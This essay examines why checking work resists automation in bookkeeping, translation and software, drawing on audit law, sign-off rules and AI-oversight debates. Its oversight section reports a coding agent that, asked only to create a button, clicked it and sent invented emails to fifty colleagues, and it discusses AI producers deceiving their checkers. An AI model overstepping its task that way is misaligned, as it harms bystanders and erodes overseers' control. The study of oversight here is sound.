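# Why verification work resists automation after production work is automated

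## What it means to produce, check and sign off work

Most office work that ends in a document, a payment or a program has two parts: production, which is making the thing, and verification, or checking, which is finding out whether it is right. The same person often does both. Over the past half-century, machines have taken over much of the production, while people still do much of the checking. This pattern suggests the hypothesis that checking resists automation. However, computers took over the checking of sums early and completely, which counts against it.

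In bookkeeping, software posts the transactions and totals the accounts, but people close the books. At the end of a period, they go through the accounts, track down discrepancies and declare the figures final. *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations, lists both entering transactions into software and reporting or resolving discrepancies in the records among the clerks' duties.

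Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander (2026) in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, and nobody corrects most of them. In professional translation, by contrast, a translator often receives a machine draft and corrects it until it is fit for use, which is called post-editing. Industry surveys collected in *The status of post-editing in the language industry* found that more than 30% of professional translation businesses used machine translation in 2023 and more than 50% in 2025. Experts cited by Colliander warn that the more natural machine translation sounds, the harder it becomes to find the errors that matter.

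Software is the newest case. AI systems write code and people approve at least some of it, usually through a pull request, a proposed change that waits for someone to accept it into the shared code. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a team at Google where AI sped up writing so much that reviewing and integrating code became the bottleneck. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined more than 33,000 pull requests that AI systems had opened in popular code repositories and found that 61% had no recorded review. Of those that did, well over half had been reviewed only by AI systems. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that no person looked at is unknown.

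### Four activities under one name

"Verification" covers at least four activities, and much confusion about automating it comes from running them together.

A mechanical test applies a fixed rule and returns pass or fail. Reconciliation compares two independent records of the same events and explains every difference. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the rulebook for federal managers from the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives the example of matching an agency's own records against a bank's. Review checks an output against its source, its purpose or a standard. Sign-off is a decision by a named person or body to accept the output and answer for it.

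| Activity | Question | Paying a supplier | Translation | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical test | Does it obey a fixed rule? | The sums are right | Every figure in the source recurs in the translation | The automated tests pass |
| Reconciliation | Do independent records agree, and if not, why? | Order, delivery record and invoice match | No close equivalent | Old and new systems give the same totals for the same month |
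| Review | Does it fit its source, purpose or standard? | The goods suit the need | A second translator compares it with the source | A colleague reads the change |
| Sign-off | Who accepts it and answers for it? | An officer authorises payment | A project manager releases the text | A maintainer accepts the change |

The gap in the translation column is real. A translation derives from its source, so the two are not independent records. Someone has to judge whether a sentence means the right thing, because matching the two texts cannot settle it.

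Professions have long made these distinctions, though in different words. COSO, an American committee that publishes a widely used framework for financial controls, lists approvals, verifications, reconciliations and performance reviews as separate activities, any of which may be manual or automated. ISO's *Translation services* (2015), the international standard for translation companies, makes finer distinctions. A "check" is the translator's own second look, "revision" is a comparison with the source text, and "review" is a reading of the translation alone. The standard uses "verification" narrowly, to mean the project manager's confirmation that the job meets its specifications.

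### One invoice, taken apart

Suppose a university laboratory orders 40 boxes of gloves at $12 a box. The supplier delivers 38 boxes but bills the laboratory $480 for 40.

The invoice passes every mechanical test. 40 boxes at $12 each come to $480, the supplier is on file, and nobody has paid this invoice number before. It fails reconciliation because the delivery record shows only 38 boxes, and a clerk now has to find out why. Two boxes may be on a later van, or the storeroom may have miscounted. Review means judging whether the gloves are the right sort for the chemicals in the laboratory. At sign-off, an official authorises payment of $456, the price of 38 boxes, and becomes the person to blame if that was wrong.

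US federal agencies long divided their payment work into roughly these parts. In the traditional process described in GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), staff compared the order, the receiving report and the invoice. An official in the unit that had ordered or received the goods confirmed that they had arrived and met the specification. Then a certifying officer authorised the payment and could be held personally liable for it by law.

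JFMIP's *Assuring Accurate and Legal Payments*, a report by a joint programme of US financial agencies that followed up a 1977 audit, describes a partly automated payment system. Field offices typed orders, receiving reports and bills into a central computer, which matched them and prepared the payments. Certifying officers still had to certify the result, although the payments were too numerous and complex for them to look at the documents behind each one.

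An organization can also drop the signature and keep the matching. Under the University of Connecticut's *Invoice Approval* rules, an invoice below $250 goes out for payment without the fiscal officer's approval, and the officer only gets a notification. The $480 glove invoice would need the officer's approval, but the university generally requires a record of receipt only for orders above $5,000 or for certain goods such as pharmaceuticals. The computer would therefore compare the invoice only with the order, and the two agree. The officer would learn of the missing boxes only by asking about them.

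A machine could also take over review alone. A program could compare the description of the gloves with the laboratory's safety rules and flag a mismatch, while clerks still matched documents and an officer still signed.

Payment can even come before verification. Under what US agencies call "fast pay", an officer may in certain circumstances authorise a payment before staff verify the delivery. Since the 1960s, agencies have also examined a random sample of small invoices instead of all of them. GAO is firm that neither practice relieves the officer of responsibility. The University of California's *Disbursements* (2011) lets a campus pay invoices below a threshold, for example $10,000, unless the department objects, so the department's silence counts as approval. In these cases, organisations decided to check less, or later, without any improvement in machines' ability to check. Anyone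 counting how much checking people still do should separate such decisions from changes brought about by better machines.

### What "resists automation" could mean

At least four measures could stand behind the phrase, and they need not agree.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite an earlier finding that programmers using Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. The share of working hours spent on checking is easy to misread because it also depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a job takes ten hours, eight for making and two for checking. If a machine cuts the making to one hour, checking's share rises from 20% to 67%, though it still takes two hours. If another tool then cuts checking to one hour, its share is still 50%, even though software has taken over half the work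 of checking.

The number of jobs is another measure, and it depends on demand as much as on technology. In the example, the time needed for each piece of work falls from ten hours to three. If customers want no more of the product than before, most of the workers lose their jobs. If they want four times as much, the total rises from ten hours to twelve, eight of them spent checking. Occupational statistics also often count producers and checkers together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.5 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in the United States in 2025 and expects a 6% fall by 2035, but it groups people who enter data with people who reconcile it.

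The machine's error rate as a checker is closest to what most people mean when they call checking "hard to automate". It consists of two rates, because a checker can miss a wrong output or raise a false alarm over a correct one. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. If 10 invoices in 1,000 are wrong, a program that approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches none of the errors. Both rates need to be compared with those of a person who checks the same items.

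The last element is the legal power to approve. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, an official who certifies a federal payment is responsible for the facts in the supporting records, the computation and the payment's legality, and must repay money wrongly paid because of an inaccurate certificate. Private bodies make similar rules. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that open-source software projects have introduced policies that generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. Even if the software improves, such rules stay the same until somebody changes them.

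The federal payment system that JFMIP studied was heavily automated in terms of clerks' hours, but only people could approve payments. By contrast, no fiscal officer needs to approve a small invoice at the University of Connecticut, although that doesn't show whether the software is good at detecting bad invoices. A claim that verification resists automation could be true on one of these measures and false on the others.

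### Language models, agents and the people who oversee them

Most AI systems that translate and write code today are language models. A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text it is given. By repeating that step, it can write a paragraph, a translation or a page of code. Its developers first train it on a vast body of existing writing, then on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers, which can come from people, automated tests or other models. This process does not guarantee that a fluent answer is correct.

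An AI agent is a language model that can act by using tools. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command, often for many rounds without a person stepping in. The overseer therefore has to check the agent's actions as well as its output. A coding agent may delete data or read a secret file while producing good code, and a reviewer who sees only the code won't find out. Boonstra recounts asking an agent to create a button. The agent then clicked it, connected to an old email system that had no safeguards, and sent invented messages to fifty colleagues.

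Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. The sample was not representative, but the result suggests that a developer can review code carefully and, during the same task, sign off on an agent's actions without checking them closely.

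For people who build and supervise AI systems, checking matters at two stages. During use, it can catch a wrong output before it causes harm. During training, every score is the result of a check, so if the checker cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, training will reward both. That problem grows as models take on work that their overseers would struggle to judge. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided, for instance by having another model point out flaws. Bookkeepers, translators and programmers are worth studying closely because they have dealt with a milder form of this problem for years.

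### Four explanations

Four accounts of why people have kept the checking compete with one another:

- Checking is harder to mechanise than producing, because it draws on knowledge of facts and purposes that the output itself does not contain.
- Sign-off stays human because law, clients and employers want someone who can answer for a mistake.
- Checking is the scarce and costly step, so it becomes the bottleneck once production is cheap, even if it is no harder than it ever was.
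- Machines took the easy checks first, and what people now call verification is the hard remainder.

These accounts can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. Suppose a machine checked invoices as accurately as the best clerk. The clerk's role should shrink quickly if difficulty was the obstacle, but if answerability was, an officer will go on signing, perhaps without reading. The cost account bears more on which checks organisations drop. It implies that they will drop any check that costs more than the errors it would catch, whether a person or a machine does it, and a $250 threshold looks much like an example of this.

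The historical record can distinguish the other two explanations. If checking is inherently harder to mechanise, machines should generally have been able to produce a given kind of output long before they could check it. If people are simply left with the checks that machines can't yet do, the record should show machines taking over one check after another while people moved on to the rest. The explanations also have different implications for the future. Under the second, the checking left to people could keep shrinking, while under the first, checking would remain harder to mechanise than production.

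## The view that checking is harder to mechanise than producing

The most ambitious explanation for why people still do the checking is that it is harder to mechanise than producing. If so, the pattern in bookkeeping, translation and software comes more from the nature of the work than from liability law or wage costs. One argument is that a producer can stop at one acceptable output, while a checker has to rule out every error, often using facts that the output does not contain. Another is that people recognise bad work using skills they cannot put into words.

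### One good output against every possible error

A checker has to deal with whatever the producer chose to make. A translator who is unsure of an idiom can use a plainer phrase that she knows to be right, but a reviser who comes across the idiom in somebody else's draft has to find out whether it fits.

Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, makes this point about formal grammars, which are sets of rules that define which strings of symbols count as sentences. A program can produce a sentence by applying the rules at random until it finishes. To recognise one, it has to work out whether any sequence of rules leads to a given string. For richer grammars that takes far longer, and for the most general ones no program can always do it. But Peyrichou warns against concluding that producing is easy, because random sentences are rarely what people want, and producing one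 that expresses a given meaning in a given form can be as hard as recognition, or harder.

The number of acceptable answers also matters. Most sentences have several good translations, and a translator needs only one of them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that producing gets easier as the share of correct answers grows, while a checker may have to separate borderline answers from bad ones. Having many correct answers doesn't always make checking hard, though. Infinitely many numbers are odd, but the last digit is enough to tell whether a given number is one of them. Checking gets hard when the boundary between right and wrong is complicated, as it usually is in translation.

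Showing that an error exists is also much easier than showing that none does. *The verification asymmetry* (Saghir, 2026) describes this difference in computer security, where an attacker can prove that a bug exists with one example, but no example can prove to a defender that all the bugs are gone. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had earlier made the same complaint about software tests, saying in a remark quoted in *Testing v. informal reasoning* that they can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

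Suppose a translation has 500 sentences, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an error. On average five sentences are wrong, and the chance that the text has no errors is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, each sentence still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one error survives is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. To bring that down to 5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 99% of the errors.

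A second reviewer who also catches 90% would achieve this, but only if the two miss different things. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) models checkers who share a blind spot, so that some errors get past all of them. If a fifth of the errors in the translation are like this, perhaps because none of the reviewers knows the client's terminology, then however many reviewers there are, each sentence still has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, and the text has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. A reviewer who also wrongly flags 2% of the correct sentences will raise about ten false alarms in this text, alongside four or five real errors.

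However, these figures show only that a flawless text is hard to get, whoever is responsible for it. They don't show that checking is harder than producing. A translator who made errors in only 0.1% of sentences and had no reviewer would deliver a text with the same 39% chance of an error. Checking looks harder because people tend to call production finished when a usable draft exists, but checking finished only when no errors are left. If production had to meet the same standard as checking, the original translator would fail more than 99 times in 100. The argument does explain a division of labour in which machines could take over production by meeting the lower standard, while whoever checks their work must meet the higher one.

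### Facts that are not in the output

The glove invoice passed every mechanical test, and nobody could have told from it that two boxes were missing. *Rethinking Verifiability* uses the term "privileged information" for what a checker needs but does not know how to work out from the problem and the proposed solution. Its example is a maths competition problem. If a program has the official answer, it can mark a contestant's answer instantly. If it doesn't, checking an answer with no working shown is almost as hard as solving the problem.

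In translation and software, the missing information is often what somebody wanted. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of the request "fix the authentication bug". Whoever types this assumes the model has information about which login system they use, what counts as a bug and what "fixed" would look like. Without that information, a model can still write a plausible fix by guessing, but a checker can't verify the fix by guessing, so missing information hampers checking more than drafting.

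*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) describes the same problem in scientific papers. An author knows which evidence supports which claim and on what assumptions, but readable prose leaves out much of this structure because nobody wants to read a list of every assumption. The author works out the argument once, and every reviewer then has to reconstruct it. If an AI system wrote the paper, there may never have been an argument behind the prose to reconstruct.

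However, a machine that lacks the facts needed for a check can do the check once it has them. A computer with access to the delivery records will easily detect that two boxes are missing, and the federal payment system that JFMIP studied was already doing this kind of matching decades ago. The difficulty lasts when nobody wrote the fact down or the client hasn't yet decided what they want.

### Wentworth's counterexample

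Many people who think about overseeing AI start from the opposite intuition, that checking is easier than producing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) briefly defends this intuition on the grounds that producing something good requires searching a vast space of possibilities, whereas evaluating one candidate does not. Anyone with a reliable checker can also build a producer by proposing candidates and testing each one, although the search may take impossibly long. *Rethinking Verifiability* explains that there is no general way to turn a producer into a checker. A good producer may only ever come up with some of the right answers, so its failure to produce a particular answer does not show that the answer is wrong.

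John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking is not generally easier than producing. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and ends is enough, but no method can tell for every program whether it halts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts or runs forever. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* presents a version of the proof. The usual argument supposes that such a procedure exists. A programmer could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if the verdict is "runs forever". Either verdict is wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

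The theorem is about a checker that must handle every possible program. Many individual programs are easy to judge, such as one with no loops or recursion, which clearly stops.

Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, using objects in his house, such as his keyboard, water bottle and refrigerator, as examples. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to do better. He expects that if people hand alignment research to AI systems, the work will likewise have flaws that the people in charge fail to see. Wentworth presents this as his best guess at where he differs from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who is more hopeful about such delegation.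 Some readers thought that he had misdescribed Christiano's view.

A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* adds examples from ordinary work. A reader of a medical paper about inflammation after skull surgery can look for clumsily invented data, but can't reliably tell from the paper alone whether the result is correct. Someone who built one of a hundred parts for a product that failed may never learn whether that part caused the failure.

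### Sending work back, and asking for help

The people who replied to the halting example mostly accepted the mathematics but questioned its relevance. One commenter compared the problem to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall", but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, anyone who wants a program that halts can reject every program that doesn't obviously halt, so the checker needs to recognise only the clear cases.

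Another reply was that the comparison was unfair. In the mathematics behind the intuition, verifying means checking a proof that a solution is correct, and whoever supplied the halting program had not provided one. Checking stays easy if the customer demands a proof and rejects any that is too hard to follow.

The most important reply for overseeing AI is that a flaw can be easier to confirm than to find. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one in a particular place. An overseer could therefore use one AI system to look for flaws in another's work. Jan Leike, also an alignment researcher, makes this case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, arguing that if a model points out a possible bug, he can judge whether it is one much more easily than he could have found it. One participant in the discussion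 of Wentworth's post had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody had pointed them out.

But confirming one flaw does not show that none remain. Suppose the second AI system reports a bug, a programmer fixes it, and they repeat this until the system reports no more. Either the program is now free of bugs or it still has some that the system can't find, and the programmer can't tell which. The problem is worse if the producer is trying to deceive the checker, because it will look for work that seems clear but isn't, and sending back unclear work won't catch that.

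The two sides also had different standards in mind. A sceptic argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing a problem meant a death sentence, the sceptic said, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The other side replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is often enough to make delegation work. The 500-sentence translation raises the same difficulty, because producing it also looks hopeless if it has to be perfect.

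The optimists' case depends heavily on the right to send work back, and that right varies by occupation. A clerk can refuse to pay until a delivery record turns up, and a software maintainer can reject a change for being too long to follow. A reviser can ask for a clearer translation, but if the original contract is ambiguous, the translation may have to be ambiguous too. If she rejects every sentence she is unsure of, she will reject many good ones and miss the deadline.

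Sometimes the people in charge can restrict the producer instead. Most websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code for web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. They offer a few simple formatting marks, which leave much less to check.

### When a short certificate exists

The mathematical form of the intuition comes from the open question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate, evidence that a computer can check within such a limit. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve.

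*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a standard example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product, finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that, for some constraints on text, a program can quickly test whether a string meets the constraint, but generating one that does is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

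The intuition that checking is easier than solving holds within NP, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this supports only a modest claim about work in general. The certificate also covers only one of the two possible answers. A reader can show that a translation contains an error by pointing to the bad sentence and explaining why it is bad, but there is usually no short certificate that it contains no errors, and the reader has to judge all 500 sentences.

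A certificate from the producer can make the checker's task much easier. Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is the product of two primes. Someone who made the number by multiplying 89 by 97 already knows the answer, but someone who sees only 8,633 has to search for factors. If the producer passes on the two factors, the checker has little more to do than one multiplication. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove something similar about software, that discovering true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements that somebody else supplies.

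In the three occupations, certificates tend to cover only part of what must be checked. A receiving report shows that 38 boxes arrived, if the storeroom counted correctly. In software, a producer can attach a proof that the code meets a written specification, and a computer can check the proof. Someone must still judge whether the specification describes what the client wanted. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests that writing the specification can take at least as much work as writing the code. Translation has no close equivalent to such a proof. A translator can add notes to explain difficult choices, but the reviser must then judge the notes.

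Ma wants scientific authors to attach a "blueprint" to each paper, a diagram that records its claims, evidence and assumptions and how they support one another. Human or AI reviewers could then inspect the argument piece by piece. The blueprint wouldn't prove the paper right, and making it would be extra work for the author, but it would save work for everyone who later checked the paper.

Quick checks also help machines learn to produce, which is the idea behind Jason Wei's "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Checking can be easier than producing even without a complete certificate. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that, on hard mathematics problems, language models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they produced correct steps.

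### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face or keep a bicycle upright without being able to state the rules they follow, and Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In 2014 the economist David Autor used the idea to explain which work had not been automated. To automate a task, a programmer had to write out its rules. Tasks that called for judgement and common sense stayed with people because nobody could state the rules, a problem Autor named "Polanyi's paradox".

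Checking relies on a lot of tacit knowledge. An experienced bookkeeper may feel that a payment looks odd before she can say why. But producing relies on it too, and a good translator can't state the rules for a good sentence any better than a reviser can. On this argument alone, both jobs should have resisted automation equally. Autor also discussed machine learning as a way round the paradox, because a program can infer from examples what nobody can spell out. That is how machines became good at translating and writing code. Tacit knowledge would protect checking more than producing only if learning from examples worked less well for checking.

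There is a formal reason to think that checking might be harder to mechanise than producing. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a learner that sees an endless stream of correct statements but none labelled as wrong. The learner knows a list of candidate "languages", each a possible set of all the correct statements, but not which one is true. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that such a learner can eventually produce new correct statements for any list of infinite languages. Karbasi and colleagues prove that it can work out whether another system's outputs include false statements only when it could also identify the true language, which it can't do for most lists.

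Roughly, a producer can stay close to the examples it has seen, but a checker has to decide whether unfamiliar work is wrong. Correct examples alone may never be enough to decide that.

If the learner also sees false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every list that the model covers. In this idealised model, every statement is either right or wrong and the learner has unlimited time, so the model can't predict how many labelled mistakes a real checking program would need, or how often that program would err. It does suggest why tacit knowledge could have protected checking from automation for longer. People have saved a great many finished translations and programs, but far fewer drafts in which an expert marked the mistakes.

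That shortage need not last. A machine translation paired with a post-editor's correction is a labelled mistake, as is a rejected code change with the reviewer's comments or a ledger entry that a bookkeeper reversed. An organisation that keeps these records can use them to train a checking program, even if none of its staff can explain how they spotted the errors. It would still have no examples of judgements that leave no record, such as those of a project manager who knows that a client hates a certain phrase but has never written it down.

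## The view that sign-off stays human because someone must be answerable

Many people expect that somebody would still have to sign the results even if an organisation collected enough of those marked mistakes to train a checking program that never missed an error. On this view, a signature mainly settles in advance who pays, who loses a licence and who might go to prison if the work is wrong, and a program has no money, licence or freedom to lose.

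If everyone knew that an automated checker never erred, a human signature would be a formality, because there would be nothing to blame the signer for. But investors and patients usually can't test the checker or see whether anyone ran it, changed its settings or ignored the result. Some sign-off decisions also have no correct answer for a checker to find. An accountant who judges that a company will probably survive another year is taking a risk on other people's behalf, and those people may want the accountant to share it.

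### Why owners pay for audits

The shareholders of a large company own it but don't run it. The managers know far more about the business and prepare the accounts by which the shareholders judge them. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this as an agency problem, in which one party acts for another who can't fully observe what it does. Owners can pay for an audit to monitor managers. Managers also have a reason to pay for one as proof of their honesty, because investors who distrust a company's accounts will pay less for its shares. By 1926 most companies on the New York Stock Exchange had outside auditors, though US law did not require them until the 1930s.

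In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that the auditor both discovers a problem in the accounts and reports it. Discovery depends on skill and effort, while reporting depends on independence, because the managers whose accounts are wrong often influence whether the auditor keeps the job. Suppose a human team discovers 80% of serious misstatements and reports 90% of those, so that 72% come to light. If a program discovered 99% but reported only half of those, just 49.5% would come to light, even though it discovered more.

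DeAngelo argued that an audit firm with many clients has more reason to report problems, because a scandal over one client could cost it the fees from all the others. That incentive did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving accounts that hid large debts at the energy company Enron, which paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Both firms collapsed soon afterwards. The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. AI gives firms something new to sell, and Hodge (2026) reports in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* that Britain's Financial Reporting Council has told them not to overhype their technology to sell clients extra services.

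If a company replaced its auditor with a program that reported directly to shareholders, managers would have no auditor to pressure, but they would still control which records the program received. Someone outside the company would have to verify that the records were complete and genuine, and that person would need to be as independent as an auditor.

### What the rules require

Laws and professional rules differ in whether they require a person to check the work, to sign it, or both.

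For companies listed in the United States, the audit firm signs the audit report and names the partner in charge in a separate public filing. US auditing standards make that partner responsible for supervising the work and require a second experienced reviewer to approve the report before the firm issues it. In Britain, section 503 of the Companies Act 2006 requires the "senior statutory auditor", an individual, to sign "in his own name, for and on behalf of the auditor". Under the Act, this person takes on no extra civil liability by signing. The EU's audit directive also requires the signature of at least one individual auditor who carried out the audit for the firm, and requires the firm's lead partner to be "actively involved" in the work.

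Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify in each quarterly and annual report that "the signing officer has reviewed the report", that as far as they know it contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Under a separate section, an executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the offence is wilful. Executives rely on subordinates, who often sign internal certificates of their own, rather than re-examining the ledger themselves. Section 302 doesn't prohibit machines from doing much of the checking they rely on.

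For translations, the ISO standard requires a second person to revise the text, but many official uses of a translation depend only on a certificate. US immigration rules require a full English translation of any foreign-language document. The translator must certify that the translation is "complete and accurate" and that they are competent to translate, but the rules don't prescribe any method of checking. Under the British government's guidance, a certified translation can carry the name and contact details of either the translator or a representative of the translation company, who need not have translated any of it.

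The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the plainest rules on AI. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", the lines in which contributors put their names to a proposed change. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, add their own tag and take full responsibility. By adding the tag, contributors certify only that they have the right to submit the code under its licence, as set out in the Developer Certificate of Origin, so they could truthfully sign off code that doesn't work. The duty to review is separate and harder to enforce. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that the developer Sasha Levin promised the other maintainers a written policy but made no commitment to enforce it.

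Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively, but it doesn't generally require anyone to examine or sign each output. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, but not most software that matches invoices, translates or writes code. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can, among other things, ignore an output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 14 requires people to check individual outputs only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match from such a system unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, although lawmakers may lift this requirement for policing and border control. These duties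 were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

| Rule | Must a person check? | Must a person sign? |
|---|---|---|
| US audit of a listed company | Yes, a partner supervises and a second reviewer approves | The firm signs |
| UK company audit | Yes, under auditing standards | Yes, in their own name |
| EU company audit | Yes, a partner must take an active part | Yes |
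| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | Yes, executives review the report | Yes |
| US immigration translation | The rule prescribes no check | Yes, the translator certifies |
| Linux kernel | Yes, all AI-generated code | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee; two must confirm each biometric match | No |

Only the kernel rule and the biometric rule require a person to go through every item. Audits have always relied on samples, and the partner who signs one has personally seen only a small part of the evidence. This leaves plenty of checking that machines could do. In April 2026 EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, announced AI agents that would support 160,000 audits around the world. An auditor can therefore still sign each audit while far fewer people do the checking, so the need for someone answerable may by itself keep few people in these jobs.

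### Lawyers and invented citations

American courts offer a test of whether punishing the people who sign makes them keep checking. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and quotations. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing, and the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts.

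In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it gave him several decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, without reading any of the cases it cited. In 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file, so LoDuca could not excuse himself by saying that Schwartz had done the research.

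Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that lawyers still check because of such penalties. In Cao's model, an evaluator inspects work only while *g* × Δ*q* is at least *c*, where *g* is how reliably inspection can tell good work from an imitation, from zero to one, Δ*q* is how much is at stake in telling them apart, and *c* is the cost of inspecting one item. As imitations improve, *g* falls and *c* rises. Penalties raise Δ*q*, so checking can remain worthwhile.

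Suppose looking up every citation in a brief costs a lawyer $200 in working time, one AI-drafted brief in fifty contains an invented case, and the check catches it nine times in ten. The lawyer then catches an invented case in 1.8% of briefs. Even if the court would notice every invented case that got through, checking is worth the money only if the penalty would cost the lawyer more than about $11,000. The *Mata* fine was smaller than that, but lost clients and public embarrassment could easily make up the difference.

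Cao contrasts the law with scientific peer review. Of 300 papers examined from the submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, at least 50 contained invented citations, and each of those had got past three to five expert reviewers. Reviewers lose almost nothing when they miss a false citation. But a lawyer who files a brief is more like a paper's author than its reviewer, and these authors submitted invented references even though they had reputations to lose.

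It's also unclear how well the sanctions work. Cao states that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs before filing them, but the court cases don't measure how many do. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred decisions worldwide about invented material in court filings, many involving people without a lawyer. In the Alabama case *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge decided that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers enough. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers in the case, removed them from it and referred them to the state bar, which can take away a licence. Continuing new cases could mean that lawyers are ignoring the threat, or that many more now use AI and a small share of them are careless. Either way, the penalties give lawyers a reason to check.

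### Utah lets an AI prescribe

The opposing view is that the rules require human sign-off only because lawmakers wrote them when machines couldn't do the work, and that lawmakers will rewrite them once machines do it well enough.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can, together with an industry's regulator, suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time and collect data on what happens. Its director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare that practitioners regard the legal boundaries between medical jobs as "kind of sacred", but that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

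In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a price starting at $4.99 a month and three stages of supervision. In the first stage, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from an approved list of skin treatments, and it cannot treat children or severe cases. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports the company's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

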